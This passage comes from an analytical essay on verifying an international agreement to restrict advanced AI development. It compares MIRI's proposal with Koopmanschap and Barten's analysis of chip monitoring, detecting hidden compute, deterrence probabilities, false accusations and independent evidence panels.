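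This optimism assumes that leaders share much of MIRI's fear of superintelligence. MIRI argues that such leaders would accept intrusive checks in their own countries, spend billions on improving them, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. An authority could still reach monitored chips and, in the worst case, cut their power, but small hidden sites look like other buildings. If nobody can find these sites, they write, the regime will monitor only the compute that actors choose to show.

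Both sides think that large sites are hard to hide and that monitors could track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and political obstacles out of their analysis, so they don't directly dispute MIRI's claim about political will. The two sides disagree mainly about the first two premises of the argument for detection, that dangerous research will continue to need a great deal of compute and that a verifier could find every place with that much.

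With more political will, the search could extend to smaller sites. If each inspector visited two buildings a day for 230 days a year, about 2,200 inspectors could check a million buildings annually. That would be expensive and intrusive but physically possible. But the number of buildings to check would keep growing as the threshold fell, and a threshold of eight chips would include almost any office.

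MIRI proposes to address the falling threshold by also restricting research. The plan then relies more on the other two premises, that experts are few and that their work leaves traces. Koopmanschap and Barten do not test these premises in detail, and they leave it to future work to measure how much a research ban would slow the threshold's fall. MIRI acknowledges that its definition of restricted research is unfinished. Its plan is also partly circular, because the research ban has to keep the threshold high enough for chip monitoring to work, but chip monitoring is one of the main ways to enforce the ban. Evasion that weakened either one would also weaken the other.

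### Deterrence without certainty

An agreement can deter cheating even if detection is far from certain. Suppose a successful project would be worth G to a state, while being caught would cost it L. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is a bad bet when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If punishment would harm a state four times as much as success would benefit it, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the benefit of success is nine times the harm of punishment, the chance has to exceed 90%. A state that believes secret research would give it lasting dominance over its rivals is therefore very hard to deter.

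The relevant chance, p, is also lower than the chance of detection. If a verifier has a 60% chance of finding a project in time, but other states would agree to punish it in only half of those cases, p is 30%.

Under MIRI's proposal, the response would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could go as far as disrupting or destroying the project. These threats deter by punishment. Chip controls also deter by denial, because a project with few chips that may take decades is less tempting even if nobody ever finds it.

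Fear of AI might also deter states from cheating. Some readers of Plan A doubt that a government frightened enough to sign such an agreement would then secretly build the system it feared. Others reply that fear would lead the two sides to agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly beyond it.

### False accusations

If a verifier accused every state with an estimated 56% chance of cheating, 44% of those accusations would be wrong. False alarms also accumulate over time. An honest state with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year has a 40% chance of at least one within ten years. Among ten such states, at least one false alarm is almost certain over the same period.

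An error could do serious harm. Curveball's invented mobile laboratories were part of the American case for invading Iraq. In an AI agreement, a false accusation might also end the restraint the agreement had achieved. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's scenario because total compute keeps growing while software progress is paused. Compute would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040.

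Under those assumptions, ending the agreement over a small hidden project could be more dangerous than the project itself, which would use a tiny share of the world's chips. The verifier needs responses it can reverse. A 10% chance that a hidden project exists might justify a question, and a 30% chance might justify a visit. Sanctions should require a much higher probability, and an attack on a data centre should require near-proof. These figures are only illustrations, but states could agree on actual thresholds before the first dispute.

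### Who judges the evidence

Two honest governments can look at the same signals and reach different conclusions because they start with different priors. With a combined ratio of 24, the results are:

| Estimate before the signals | Estimate after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 30% | 91% |

A rival that already distrusts the accused would find the evidence nearly conclusive, while a neutral state might ask for more. The rival may also want to exaggerate the evidence, or to understate it if it has a secret project of its own.

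An independent technical panel could reduce the disagreement by judging only the likelihood ratios. It could, for example, measure how often honest companies lose track of chips or fail to explain their power use, and decide which signals repeat the same information. Governments would still have their own priors, but they would be arguing about the same evidence. Tips from intelligence services would be hard to include, because the panel can't estimate a source's reliability if the government won't identify the source.

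Someone still has to decide how to respond to the panel's findings. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to later research to determine what should trigger a response and how to settle disputes. MIRI's draft treaty requires consensus for an inspection, so China could refuse one even if the United States' estimate were 91%. The United States would then have to choose between accepting the refusal and acting outside the treaty.
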